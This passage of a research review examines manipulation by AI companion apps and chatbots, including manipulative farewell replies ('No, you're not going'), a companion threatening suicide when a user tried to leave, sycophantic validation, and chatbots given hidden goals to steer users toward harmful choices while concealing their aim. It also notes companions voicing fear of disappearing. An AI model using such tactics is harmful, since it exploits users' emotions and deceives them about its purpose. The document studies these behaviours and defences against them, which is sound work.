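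On the five ordinary companion apps, 37.4% of replies used at least one manipulative tactic, with rates ranging from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. The sixth app, Flourish, focuses on mental health and produced no manipulative replies, so companies can evidently build a companion that doesn't manipulate people who want to leave. De Freitas says in the Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025) that the overall figure was much larger than the team had expected.

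Some of these replies are fairly mild. The most common tactic was premature exit, with replies like "You're leaving already?", which a friend might well say. Without that category, about a quarter of the replies would still count as manipulative.

The audit shows what the apps wrote, but not what caused it. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai, the researchers talked to randomly chosen popular characters, so a possessive goodbye may come from the way someone wrote the character. De Freitas and colleagues say it is still unclear whether the tactics come from developers' instructions or model training, and whether designers know how common they are. This uncertainty matters a great deal under Susser and colleagues' definition of manipulation, which requires intent, and much less under Klenk's.

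People in long relationships with companions describe stronger pressure. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (Hiniker, 2026) reports a diary and interview study of 16 young adults with AI romantic partners. The companions coaxed them to keep talking, claimed to need their care and escalated the relationship unprompted. One threatened suicide when the user suggested breaking up. The paper concludes that companies design these systems to retain users. Companies have a profit motive to do so, but users' accounts can't establish what the designers intended.

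### What kept people talking

De Freitas and colleagues tested whether such replies work. They had 1,161 adults chat for 15 minutes with "Jessie", a companion they built on GPT-4. Each participant then chose one of three ready-made goodbyes to send. Jessie replied with either a plain farewell or one of five manipulative ones from the audit, assigned at random. Participants could then leave or chat for up to ten more minutes.

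The table gives averages for that experiment. Its last column comes from a separate experiment, in which 1,137 people only read an exchange and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

| Jessie's reply | Seconds spent after it | Messages sent after it | Negative reactions among people who wrote back | Intention to quit the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain farewell | 16 | 0.23 | not coded | 46 |
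| Fear of missing out ("I want to say one more thing") | 98 | 3.60 | 4% | 43 |
| Restraint ("No, you're not going") | 63 | 1.59 | 33% | 74 |
| Pressure to respond ("I didn't even get an answer!") | 55 | 1.46 | 11% | 60 |
| Premature exit ("You're leaving already?") | 43 | 0.98 | 6% | 48 |
| Emotional neglect ("I exist solely for you, remember?") | 42 | 0.93 | 21% | 70 |

People stayed longer after each of the five manipulative replies than after the plain one. News reports often say such tactics raise engagement up to 14-fold, a figure that refers to the number of messages people sent after Jessie mentioned "one more thing". In absolute terms, they sent about three more messages and stayed 82 seconds longer. After the needy reply, which is closest to "I'll miss you", people stayed an extra 26 seconds.

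Part of the effect may have little to do with emotion. The plain farewell ended the conversation by wishing people a peaceful day, while most of the others gave them something to answer. Someone who reads that Jessie has one more thing to say will naturally ask what it is, and that reply worked best even though it was the least emotional of the five. An unemotional question, such as which city the person lives in, might have kept people nearly as long, but the experiment didn't test one.

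The participants also said goodbye because the researchers told them to, so some may not have wanted to leave. But many of the extra messages were attempts to leave. In a sample of 250 conversations in which people wrote back, 75% of them repeated that they were leaving. About 43% were polite, and one person told Jessie, "You take care of yourself too."

Afterwards, participants rated how curious, angry and guilty they had felt when they read Jessie's reply, and how much they had expected to enjoy continuing the chat. The researchers used mediation analysis, which checks whether a message raised a feeling and whether the people who felt it more also chatted more. Curiosity helped explain the effect of "one more thing" on every measure. Anger helped explain why all five replies led people to write more, but not why they stayed longer. Guilt and expected enjoyment explained none of the effects.

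The absence of guilt among participants doesn't show that real users feel none. Participants had known Jessie for 15 minutes, whereas about half of Replika's users have a romantic relationship with their companion, according to an earlier finding by De Freitas reported in the Harvard Gazette.

The researchers randomly assigned which messages people received, but not how people felt. People also rated their feelings after they had left or stayed, so, as self-perception theory suggests, someone who had just typed "Sure what is it?" might have inferred from their own reply that they had been curious.

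However, a further experiment with 1,160 people gives some reason to think they weren't confused about their enjoyment. Compared with a plain farewell, "One more thing" raised their curiosity by 15 to 18 points out of 100 and again kept them talking. Their expected enjoyment didn't change, though it should have risen if they had taken their lingering as a sign that they liked Jessie's company.

This counts slightly against the second prediction, that people credit a feeling to the relationship rather than to the product's design. But the researchers reminded participants of the cue by asking how they felt right after Jessie's farewell. Participants also had hardly any relationship to credit. The researchers found no difference between 5-minute and 15-minute chats, but neither is much like six months of nightly conversation.

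### Noticing a tactic and staying anyway

The fifth prediction was that people notice and resist cues that clash with the situation more than cues that match their mood. People often say "one more thing" as they part, and hardly anyone objected to it. Being grabbed by the arm clashes with a polite goodbye, and a third of those who wrote back reacted negatively, with remarks such as "Are you threatening me?" Similarly, among people who only read the exchanges, restraint and emotional neglect raised the intention to quit the most, while "one more thing" and "You're leaving already?" had no detectable effect.

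People seem to resist clashing cues more, but it is less clear whether they notice them more. Readers rated all five replies as more manipulative than a neutral one, including the "one more thing" hook. De Freitas and colleagues suggest that this hook can prolong use without being detected, but the readers' ratings suggest that people detect it and don't much mind.

People who resisted also didn't leave the chat sooner. Those whom Jessie "grabbed" stayed about four times as long as those who received a plain farewell. A company that measures only time on the app would count an indignant user's longer stay as a success, although that user might later delete the app.

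In a 2026 summary of the research, De Freitas and colleagues add that curiosity does less to keep people in the chat when they sense an intent to manipulate them, an effect the researchers call a cognitive defence. This fits the third prediction, that a cue has less effect once people notice where it comes from, although here people noticed the cue's purpose rather than its source.

None of this tests the other half of the fifth prediction, because Jessie's farewells didn't depend on anyone's mood and could suit a parting whether the person leaving was cheerful or miserable.

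### Companions that copy the user's mood

AI companions in everyday use adjust to their users' moods. For *Illusions of Intimacy*, Chu, Gerard and colleagues (2025) collected more than 30,000 companion chats, typically about five turns long, from screenshots that people had posted on Reddit in 2022 and 2023. Software transcribed the screenshots and scored each turn from 0 to 1 for each of eight emotions.

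The companions' replies tended to express the same emotions as the messages they answered, and they matched positive emotions more closely than negative ones. When a user's joy score was 0.1 higher, the reply's joy score was about 0.033 higher on average. The corresponding increase was 0.031 for love, 0.017 for sadness and 0.011 for anger. Overall, the companions' replies were also more joyful and optimistic than the users' messages, and less angry.

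Chu and colleagues also measured how similar the emotions in each message and reply were:

$$\text{similarity} = \frac{\sum_i u_i c_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i u_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i c_i^2}}$$

Here u<sub>i</sub> is the user's score for emotion i and c<sub>i</sub> is the companion's. The similarity is 1 if the two express the same emotions in the same proportions, and 0 if they have no emotion in common. The average was 0.46, which the researchers report as significantly above zero. That test means little. No score can be negative, so the similarity can't be either, and even chance overlap would push the average above zero.

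Another of their tests is more convincing. They measured how closely users' and companions' emotions rose and fell together, and the match was closer in real conversations than when users and companions were paired at random. But they go too far in saying that companions amplify users' emotions. After a strongly emotional message, the replies were more emotional than the companions' own average, but the researchers didn't compare them with the message itself. This shows that the companions reflected users' emotions, but their replies could still have been less emotional than the messages they answered.

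A cue that copies someone's mood would be hard to separate from the mood. Suppose a user starts an evening in a mood M, where positive numbers are good and negative ones bad. The companion's tone is C, and it affects the user by a factor b. The user then feels:

$$F = M + bC$$

If the companion always copies a fixed fraction k of the user's mood, then C = kM, and:

$$F = (1 + bk)M$$

With invented values of b = 0.5 and k = 0.4, the user's feelings are 20% stronger than they would have been alone. Bad evenings are a little worse and good ones a little better, in proportion to the mood the user brought. The user could reasonably conclude that they just have strong moods, because they would never see the companion's tone and their own mood move in opposite directions, which would help them tell the two apart. Evenings without the app might reveal the difference, but only if the user knew they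 had started those evenings in a similar mood.

In practice, companions mirror users less closely than that. The figures from the screenshots suggest that companions copy about a third of a user's joy and a ninth of their anger, although scoring errors probably make the copying look weaker than it is. Users therefore receive many messages that don't match their mood.

A companion that copies a user's emotion expresses it after the user does. For seven of the eight emotions in the screenshots, users were usually the first to express the emotion strongly. So a user who says "I was already sad" may be right, and would be overlooking only the sadness, if any, that the reply added.

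The screenshots can't show whether anyone overlooked a companion's emotional cues. The researchers had no record of what users felt or what users thought had caused those feelings, and the scores describe only the words, which in role-play may express a character's feelings rather than the user's. People also tend to post a chat because something in it struck them, so a cue that nobody noticed is unlikely to appear in the collection. Chu and colleagues acknowledge that the posts overrepresent extreme conversations, and a moderation tool flagged more than a quarter of them as highly harmful. The "illusion" in their title is a plausible guess about users' beliefs, which they didn't measure.

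### Building a companion and crediting it with a will

Feng, Xiao and Shen (2026), in *A Life of Its Own*, interviewed ten women who had each built or modified a companion that ran on a general-purpose model. The women had added features such as memory files, tools and timers that wake the model when nobody has written to it, so they should be unusually hard to fool. Nine described their companions as romantic partners.

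One user had mentioned in passing that she regretted not attending a certain school. Later, a timer she had set woke her companion, and it searched the school's website, which moved her very much. When the interviewer asked whether it mattered that a program had triggered the search, she said the waking was programmed but the search was "something he decided at that moment."

This is partly accurate as a description of the software. She had written no instruction to look up the school, and the model's output did determine what happened after the timer went off, but that doesn't establish whether the model wanted or decided anything. Other participants made the same distinction more cautiously. One said her companion felt like a being with a soul, although she knew that AI had no consciousness. Another valued their companion's independent personality while accepting that the personality might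 be simulated.

These accounts count against the fourth prediction, that configuring a chat makes people feel more like its author. The women had configured far more than most users will, and they still credited the companion with what it did. Some deliberately reduced their own role. One deleted much of the prompt that defined her companion's character because the companion had objected that it was too controlling. Another set up an email account so that her companion could write to pen pals without her reading the letters.

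Wegner's conditions explain this better than the prediction does. The woman with the timer hadn't thought of searching for the school before it happened, and the model was another obvious cause, so she had no reason to feel that the search was her own doing. People should feel that they caused a reply when it is the one they had in mind, but these women were hoping for replies they hadn't thought of.

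The users still felt in charge of the arrangement. One made her companion's access to her computer read-only after it altered her files, and another required their companion to ask before spending money. People who used Google DeepMind's creative tool similarly felt in control of the process without feeling that the result was theirs.

*Large Language Lovers* (Lee, Bo and colleagues, 2026) found similar beliefs among people with less technical involvement. The researchers analysed about 42,000 Reddit posts and comments, surveyed 43 people with AI companions and interviewed 13. Some respondents wrote detailed instructions for their companion's personality. Others preferred to discover it, and reported that their companions had chosen their own names without steering. Yet some companions had picked names based on the user's traits.

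In such a case, the user may be crediting the companion with something that came from the user. The students who answered questions with a confederate's fingers resting on theirs did this when they gave the confederate part of the credit for their own knowledge. This is the reverse of mistaken ownership, and companions that copy their users may encourage it. Not everyone makes the mistake, though, and one interviewee thought their companion flirted because it was mirroring them.

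### Who gets the credit and who gets the blame

The second prediction is that users attribute a feeling to the relationship and overlook the product's design. A natural test of this came in August 2025, when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as the model behind ChatGPT and many people found that their companions had changed overnight. Lee and colleagues began their study after this change.

After the update, interviewees and survey respondents described their companions as "censored" or "lobotomized". They generally saw the update as something the company had done to the companion, rather than a change in the companion itself. Survey respondents rated the company's influence on their relationship about as high as the companion's, with no significant difference.

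However, users tended to attribute the old model's warmth to the companion itself and the new model's coolness to the company, although OpenAI had trained both. When companions voiced a fear of disappearing, some people took this as a sign of a self-preservation instinct, and such moments often deepened the bond. Users seem to think about a product's design mainly when something goes wrong. That would fit the weather study's finding that people look for an outside cause of a bad mood more than of a good one, though that study is weak support.

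One exception was a respondent who welcomed GPT-5 because their companion was "no longer mindlessly sycophantic", which implies that they had recognised the earlier flattery as a flaw in the model.

### Knowing the mechanism without knowing the purpose

These interviews can be read as showing that users understand their relationships with AI companions. A participant in Lee and colleagues' research loved a companion while "knowing that he's not human and he doesn't love me back." That person was not mistaken about where the affectionate words came from, and perhaps not about their own feelings either.

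Some people also seem to choose how seriously to take the fiction. Among the 22 adults who chatted with Day in Yun and colleagues' study, one man treated it as a friend until that stopped being useful, then treated it as a tool. Another let it behave freely, explaining, "I'll let you be you." A person who can adopt and drop an attitude like this is suspending disbelief, much as the philosopher Tom Roberts suggests.

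Knowing the cause of a feeling doesn't make it go away, either. One of the women who had built a companion felt hurt when it forgot things about her, even though she knew this was an engineering problem. "He himself isn't like that," she said. She then discussed design changes with her companion to keep it from happening again.

The other reading is that knowing how language models work does very little to help a user understand why a particular message arrived. Feng and colleagues support this with a separate study of the code behind twelve open-source companions and assistants. The companion app Miru instructs its model to read a long absence as possible coldness, and it treats a long silence as a reason to send a light greeting. It also keeps notes about the relationship, which record how the user responded to earlier approaches, and the researchers found no code that displays them. A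 user who understands language models may still be unaware of all this when the greeting arrives.

Another companion, pulse, runs its model on a timer and has it choose between activities such as exploring and resting. Even if the model selects resting, the program saves a short note about the interval and includes it in later prompts, so the companion can tell the user about its afternoon. A user might feel touched that it had been living its own life, but the timer and saved note created that impression.

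The researchers read this code without running it, and they couldn't inspect commercial apps. But the systems differ in ways that a conversation wouldn't reveal. The companion N.E.K.O stops contacting users for a while after they say goodbye. In the dylan-heartbeat project, the model has to produce a special marker to stay silent, and the program sends anything else to the user's phone. The same "thinking of you" message could mean different things in different apps.

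These two readings are compatible. The interviews are good evidence that many committed users know a machine is writing to them, and the code is good evidence that this knowledge leaves out a lot. Neither study asked users to explain the purpose of a particular message and then checked their answers. Some messages sent to the women who built their own companions may have had no purpose, since nobody had instructed the model to look up that school, for example.

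### People these studies miss

The people in these studies differ a great deal, so a finding about one group may not hold for another. Chu and colleagues infer from overlaps between Reddit communities that users of AI companions tend to be young men. All ten of Feng and colleagues' interviewees were women, as were 11 of the 13 people in Lee and colleagues' study. This may be because the screenshots came mostly from forums about companion apps, while the interviewees used general-purpose models.

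Feng and colleagues recruited people who had posted publicly about their companions, and Lee and colleagues recruited mainly from communities devoted to AI relationships. Both teams chose people with established relationships, so someone who decided that a tender message would work on anybody and deleted the app in the first week would not have qualified. The samples therefore can't show how common any belief is, and they probably leave out many of the people who saw through a cue and quit.

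The survey received 502 responses, many of them spam, and the researchers kept 43, partly by judging whether the answers seemed plausible. The questions most relevant to what users believe were about how human the companion seemed. The researchers removed these from the versions they posted in two communities, after concerns that the questions implied AI consciousness.

Interviewees also have reasons to present themselves in a certain way. Some said outsiders had told them they were mentally ill. A person who expects that reaction may stress that they know the companion is only a machine, whatever they feel in private. Someone speaking to people who share their belief that it is more than a machine might emphasize that belief instead.

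Even candid interviewees can report only the influences they noticed. People who say that a companion healed them may be right, but they can't observe how they would have felt without it. Comparing them with non-users wouldn't isolate the companion's effect either, because people seek out companions for reasons that also affect their mood. Random assignment addresses this problem, as in the trial of ChatGPT by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, but volunteers in such trials often start with no attachment to the chatbot.

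Hiniker's diary study comes closest to recording real attachments as they develop. But with 16 participants and no comparison group, it can't show whether someone who stayed after a companion begged them to would also have stayed if it had simply said goodnight.

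## Trials of chatbots with hidden goals, and of warnings

Most users of companion apps know they are talking to a machine, but few know what the company wants from the conversation. Researchers can recreate this situation by giving a chatbot a hidden goal, and can then test whether a warning makes a difference. Most of these trials are about money, politics or practical advice rather than affection, and they usually measure choices and beliefs rather than feelings.

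### Assistants with a hidden goal

In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) had 233 people discuss hypothetical decisions with an AI assistant. Some faced financial decisions, such as what to buy, and others faced emotional ones, such as how to handle a conflict. Each scenario had one good option and three harmful ones. In the emotional scenarios, the harmful options were withdrawing, venting and blaming oneself. Participants rated the options before and after the conversation.

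One assistant had instructions to help the user, a second had the hidden goal of steering the user towards a harmful option, and a third had the same hidden goal plus a list of established psychological tactics.

| What participants did | Neutral assistant | Hidden goal | Hidden goal and tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial: switched to a harmful option | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Financial: switched to the best option | 31.7% | 5.3% | 4.4% |
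| Financial: mentioned signs of an ulterior motive | 0% | 13.2% | 28.9% |
| Emotional: switched to a harmful option | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| Emotional: switched to the best option | 28.2% | 11.7% | 13.0% |
| Emotional: mentioned signs of an ulterior motive | 2.5% | 8.1% | 9.7% |

The researchers measured the gap between two proportions with Cohen's h:

$$h = 2\arcsin\sqrt{p_1} - 2\arcsin\sqrt{p_2}$$

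In the financial scenarios, the rates of harmful switches were 61.4% and 28.3%, which gives h = 0.68, between the conventional values for a medium effect (0.5) and a large one (0.8). The paper's abstract gives slightly different rates, 62.3% and 35.8%, but those would make h about 0.54, so the table's figures are probably correct.

On Sabour and colleagues' figures, people were about equally easy to steer in financial and emotional scenarios. Compared with the neutral assistant, the chatbot with a hidden goal raised the rate of switching to harmful options by 33 percentage points in financial scenarios and by about 30 in emotional ones, and the effect size h was 0.68 in both. Sabour and colleagues conclude that people are harder to manipulate about emotional matters, because fewer of them switched there, but fewer also switched there with the neutral assistant.

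Participants seem to have been less suspicious in the emotional conversations. Nearly 30% mentioned an ulterior motive after a financial talk with the assistant that used tactics, compared with 9.7% after an emotional talk, which was not significantly more than with the neutral assistant (p = .41). With an average of 39 people in each group, 9.7% is about four people. Nobody asked participants whether they suspected anything, so these percentages count only those who brought it up in their feedback, and others may have had doubts they didn't mention.

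If the difference is real, one explanation is that someone obviously gains when an assistant pushes an expensive product, while nobody seems to gain when it encourages a person to blame themselves, so people don't think to suspect a motive. Users of AI companions may also fail to suspect one, because the company sells the conversation itself.

The third assistant also used pleasant tactics far more often than unpleasant ones. In emotional scenarios, it tried to make the user feel good in 45.8% of its replies and used guilt trips in 5.1%. The tactics didn't increase harmful switches, though, so the model's frequent use of them isn't evidence that they work.

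In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) ran a larger study with 1,035 people in the United States and Britain. Each participant chose an everyday question to ask, such as what to do about feeling lonely with no one to talk to. They rated a related belief from 0 to 100 before and after exchanging five to ten messages with GPT-4o. For the loneliness question, the belief was that AI can provide emotional or mental health support. The model had a harmful hidden goal (such as making the user dependent on it), a beneficial one, or none.

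Ratings changed by an average of 15.7 points, counting changes in both directions and conversations in which the model had no hidden goal. Some of that change would happen anyway, because people rarely put a slider in exactly the same place twice. The net change was only about 3 points, judging by the reported effect size (d = 0.148) and spread. This understates the manipulation, because some of the models were pushing people the opposite way. The clearest evidence of steering is that a harmful goal doubled the odds of a shift towards the harmful belief.

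The belief about emotional support concerns AI rather than the user's own feelings. But someone who adopts it can then use it to explain why they feel better after a chat.

### Warning people about flattery

The third prediction was that a cue has less effect once people notice that it comes from outside. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, tested something close to this with 2,610 people who had been in a real dispute, for example over excluding someone. Each discussed it for eight turns with a version of GPT-4o that had instructions to treat their behaviour as reasonable and justified. Some saw no label. The others saw one of three banners above the chat:

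- The basic banner stated that the chatbot was AI, not human.
- The flattery banner stated that it was AI and might "agree with and validate you even when you are wrong".
- The fullest banner added that this had been shown to harm people's relationships and well-being.

Someone who fully believes a warning that a chatbot always agrees should ignore its praise, but has no reason to feel guilty. Suppose they think there is a 60% chance that they were in the right. A candid friend would side with them 80% of the time if they were right and 30% of the time if they were wrong, so the friend's agreement should raise the 60% to 80%. The chatbot's agreement should leave it at 60%, because the chatbot would have agreed either way.

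The basic banner had no detectable effect on any outcome measured. The two franker banners made people trust the chatbot less, see it as less objective and feel less inclined to use it again, with effects between d = 0.11 and 0.18. Neither significantly changed how right people thought they had been, or their willingness to apologise or make amends.

Ibrahim and colleagues describe this as a gap between how people perceive the chatbot and how much it influences them. The measured gap is smaller than the paper's title suggests. The fullest banner significantly lowered perceived objectivity (d = 0.11), while the drop in people's belief that they had been right (d = 0.09) was not significant. A small benefit is still possible, because the confidence intervals for the two franker banners' effects on that belief reach 0.19 and 0.20, and the researchers had set 0.15 as the smallest effect worth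 caring about. The trial had no group with a candid chatbot, so it can't show how much influence there was to remove, although earlier experiments had found that flattering chatbots make people less willing to repair a conflict.

Neither of the franker banners changed how understood, validated and cared for people felt, which is the most important result for AI companions. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that the flattery may work through those feelings. Participants had also just spent eight turns giving their side of the story. If people infer their attitudes partly from what they say, as self-perception theory holds, then participants partly persuaded themselves, and a warning about the chatbot would not undo that.

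### Disclosing what the chatbot is for

The basic banner may have failed because it told people nothing new. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested this in a trial with 1,500 British adults, who discussed a policy with a chatbot arguing for it on behalf of a campaign. A third saw no label, and a third saw a prominent notice that the content was AI-generated. The rest saw that notice and the chatbot's actual instructions, including the position it would argue for, its method and the order to hide its persuasive goal.

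Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points out of 100 without a label and by 13.1 with the AI notice, but by only 6.3 when people had seen the instructions. At least 98% of every group knew that they had talked to an AI. In the group without a label, 29.5% wrongly remembered seeing one.

People who had seen the instructions did not leave the chat early. They argued back more and rated the conversation as more manipulative and the chatbot as colder, but they were not significantly angrier. It isn't clear which part of the disclosure mattered, since learning that a campaign told its chatbot to hide its aim is a reason for distrust apart from the aim itself. The remaining 6.3 points are not necessarily a failure, because the chatbot used facts and evidence, and a good argument is still good when people know its purpose.

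A shopping experiment gave a less encouraging result. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 people chose an e-book to keep from a catalogue in which the researchers had randomly picked a fifth of the books to be sponsored. Of those who used an ordinary search page that ranked sponsored books higher, 22.4% chose one, compared with 61.2% of those who used a chatbot that actively promoted them. Another group was warned that the chatbot would promote some products and saw a "Sponsored" label on each, and 55.5% still chose one.

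That reduction was not statistically significant. The published standard errors give a 95% confidence interval from a fall of about 13 points to a rise of about 1. The warning may have helped a little, but it did not halve the chatbot's influence, as the disclosure did in the policy trial. Halving it would have taken a fall of about 20 points.

People don't seem to have fully absorbed the warning. When the researchers later explained the experiment, the share who preferred their book to a dollar in cash fell by about 5 percentage points in both the warned and unwarned groups.

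The two disclosures also revealed different things. A "Sponsored" label shows that somebody has paid, which shoppers are used to, but not that the chatbot is writing its descriptions to make the sale. Accepting a sponsored book also did shoppers little harm, because the researchers had picked those books at random and the books were probably as good as the others.

### Flagging messages as they arrive

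Some tools flag individual messages during the conversation. Smith and colleagues tested their interface, DISARM, with 488 Americans who asked for advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden goal. When someone asked about managing money, for example, it would nudge them towards risky decisions. After the chatbot's third reply, about half of the participants saw a notice that it could be manipulative. From then on, a small tag appeared under each reply that used a manipulative tactic. Users could open the reply to see the phrase highlighted, the tactic explained and the hidden incentive named.

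People's beliefs moved an average of 15.3 points towards the chatbot's goal without these disclosures and 3.3 points with them (d = 0.50). This is the largest protective effect in any of these trials, but the software had almost perfect information because it took the flags from the chatbot's own plan for each reply. A real product would have to detect manipulation from the text. In a test of this on 100 replies, two of the researchers agreed with each other only moderately, and an AI classifier agreed with them barely more often than chance.

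The trial also didn't test DISARM on an honest chatbot, so it's unclear whether the notice and tags made people better at spotting manipulation or just generally distrustful, so that they would have rejected good advice too.

The tags seldom led people to confront the chatbot. Among 1,927 messages from people who used DISARM, 40.5% showed no resistance and only 4.6% challenged the chatbot's motives. People disputed its statements about six times as often as they challenged its motives. Their intention to follow its advice fell less (d = 0.52) than their trust in its good intentions (d = 0.84).

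Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues (2026), in *AI Watchdog*, used a real classifier that reads each message and makes a cartoon dog bark when it suspects manipulation. They had 150 people plan a trip to Paris and research a presentation with a chatbot that tried to steer them at ten scripted points. Its methods included flattery and claims to human experience, such as remembering the smell of bread. There were five groups of 30:

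| Protection | How often people followed the chatbot's steer |
|---|---|
| None | 71.7% |
| Briefing beforehand | 60.0% |
| Briefing beforehand, plus writing an example of manipulation | 59.3% |
| Live warning that users could dismiss | 53.7% |
| Live warning that users had to answer in writing | 63.0% |

Only the dismissable warning differed significantly from no protection (p = .004). The groups were too small to show that it was better than the others, including the version that required a written answer (p = .194).

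In every group, most people never used the button for flagging a suspicious message, and the dismissable warnings didn't make people report more manipulation afterwards. The researchers conclude that resisting manipulation and recognising it may be separate outcomes. The low use of the button is weak evidence for this, since people had little reason to click it when a warning had already flagged the same message. The ratings afterwards are better evidence, though a modest difference could easily go undetected with a group of 30.

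The classifier also raised many false alarms. In the group with dismissable warnings, about a third of the warnings appeared on turns where the script contained no manipulation. People may simply have become warier of everything the chatbot suggested. The researchers counted only the decisions where the chatbot was steering people, so their results can't rule this out.

A message correctly flagged as manipulative may not have affected the person who read it. Shen and colleagues applied several published methods of detecting manipulation to conversations from their own study and found that almost none of the scores were related to how far people's beliefs had moved. The strongest correlation was only 0.137, for a general rating of persuasiveness.

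### Three kinds of knowledge

The warnings in these trials told people quite different things:

| Trial | What people learned | What was no longer hidden | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ibrahim and colleagues; Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | The chatbot is AI | The source, which nearly everyone already knew | No detectable effect |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | It may flatter users | The technique, in general terms | Less trust, but no reliable change in views of the dispute |
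| Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | Its actual instructions | The purpose and the technique | Persuasion halved |
| Salvi and colleagues | It promotes certain labelled products | The purpose | Small, non-significant reduction |
| Poonsiriwong and colleagues | This message may be manipulative | The technique, message by message | Fewer people followed the steer |
| Smith and colleagues | This message uses a tactic, and this is its hidden incentive | The purpose and the technique, message by message | 78% less change in belief |

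A general label describes the chatbot as a whole, so users must work out which replies it applies to. Someone can accept that a chatbot flatters people and still think it was right about their own quarrel. If users are told the chatbot's purpose, they know which way it is pushing them and can allow for that without recognising its tactics. If one message is flagged, they know which sentence to reread but still have to decide what to believe instead.

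In the earlier experiments where knowledge seemed to help, people had something specific to alert them to the influence. Schachter and Singer's informed students had an exact list of the symptoms to expect, and the people who noticed the change in Goupil and colleagues' experiment had heard something odd in the sound itself. That may be why a general banner about AI does so little by comparison. We can't rank the three kinds of knowledge from the chatbot trials, though, because the trials also differed in topic, model and measure, and the two with the largest effects disclosed purpose and technique together.

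These trials hardly test the third prediction, which concerns people who don't know that a cue comes from outside themselves. A source label may matter more when the source is in doubt. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (Mitrevska, Donat and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which people's early brain responses to a smile largely disappeared when they believed the photograph was AI-generated, while responses to angry faces did not change. In the paper's own experiment with 30 people, a "Made with AI" label drew attention but had no detectable effect on a brain signal linked to emotional engagement.

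The prediction holds up fairly well for purpose and technique when the disclosure is specific and the outcome is a belief or a choice. There is much less evidence about feelings. Ibrahim and colleagues found that their warnings made no difference to whether people felt cared for. In the experiment on manipulative farewells, curiosity did less to keep people talking when they sensed manipulation, but that result concerns how they acted on the feeling, not the feeling itself.

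A trial with an AI companion could test this. When users said goodnight, the app would reply that it will miss them. One group would also see a notice that the app is AI, another would see a notice that the company earns more when people stay longer, and a third would see a flag on the message itself. The researchers would ask users how strong a pang they felt and what they thought caused it, and record how long they stayed.

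### What the law requires

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans AI systems that use subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones, to distort people's behaviour. The ban applies only if the technique appreciably impairs someone's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm.

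Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires providers to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (EUbusiness, 2026) reports that the European Commission and national authorities began enforcing the transparency rules on 2 August 2026. *Celebrating the AI Act delay?* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that the EU has put penalties for high-risk AI systems on hold, but that Article 50 is in effect.

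*EU introduces world's first AI law* (Tridwip, 2026) notes that organisations must also disclose their use of emotion-recognition systems. The Act defines these as systems that infer emotions from biometric data. A companion that infers sadness from a user's voice is probably covered, but one that infers it from typed words is not.

California's SB 243 has applied to companion chatbots since January 2026. Operators must disclose that the chatbot is AI if a reasonable person could mistake it for a human. When they know a user is a minor, they must also remind the user at least every three hours to take a break and that the chatbot isn't human. New York has required similar reminders for users of all ages since November 2025.

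| Rule in force in December 2026 | Hidden source | Hidden purpose | Hidden technique |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, ban on manipulation | Only if a signal is subliminal | Not by itself | Banned if it distorts behaviour and significant harm is likely |
| AI Act, duty to disclose AI | Yes | No | No |
| AI Act, duty to disclose emotion recognition | No | No | In part, for biometric systems |
| California's SB 243 | Yes | No | No |

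California has since gone further for children. On 10 September 2026, the governor signed SB 1119, known as Adam's Law, which requires operators either to determine every user's age or to give everyone the protections meant for minors (Eichen and Leong, 2026, *Adam's Law*). The bills signed that day also limit chatbot sessions (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). California laws normally take effect on the 1 January after the governor signs them, so Adam's Law is probably not yet in force. Session limits could restrict how long an emotional hook keeps a child talking, whether or not the child recognises the hook, but they don't reveal anything hidden.

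More rules may follow, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) lists nearly 100 chatbot bills introduced in American states this year. Their effect will depend largely on which products they cover, since people also confide in general-purpose assistants. McQue (2026), in *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country*, reports that technology companies are trying to shape safety rules to exempt some of their main products.

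The duty to disclose AI therefore addresses a kind of concealment that made no difference in the trials. The trials recruited adults who already knew what they were talking to, and the rule may matter more for a child, or for someone on a dating site who believes that a profile belongs to a person. But a companion can comply with it fully and still plead with a user not to leave. The ban on manipulation could apply if a companion threatened suicide to stop someone from leaving and the user came to serious harm. It would be hard to apply to a companion that says "I'll miss you" and keeps the user in the app for another twenty minutes.

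Rauchfleisch and Jungherr suggest a different model, the EU's regulation on political advertising. It doesn't cover chatbots, but it requires advertisers to name the sponsor and, when they use personal data for targeting, to explain how they chose the recipients. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr add that any similar disclosure for chatbots should be binding and open to audit, because a company could misstate its purpose. AI companions pose a further difficulty because sometimes nobody has chosen their words. A company could truthfully disclose that it earns more when people stay longer, but it may not know why its model wrote a particular goodbye.
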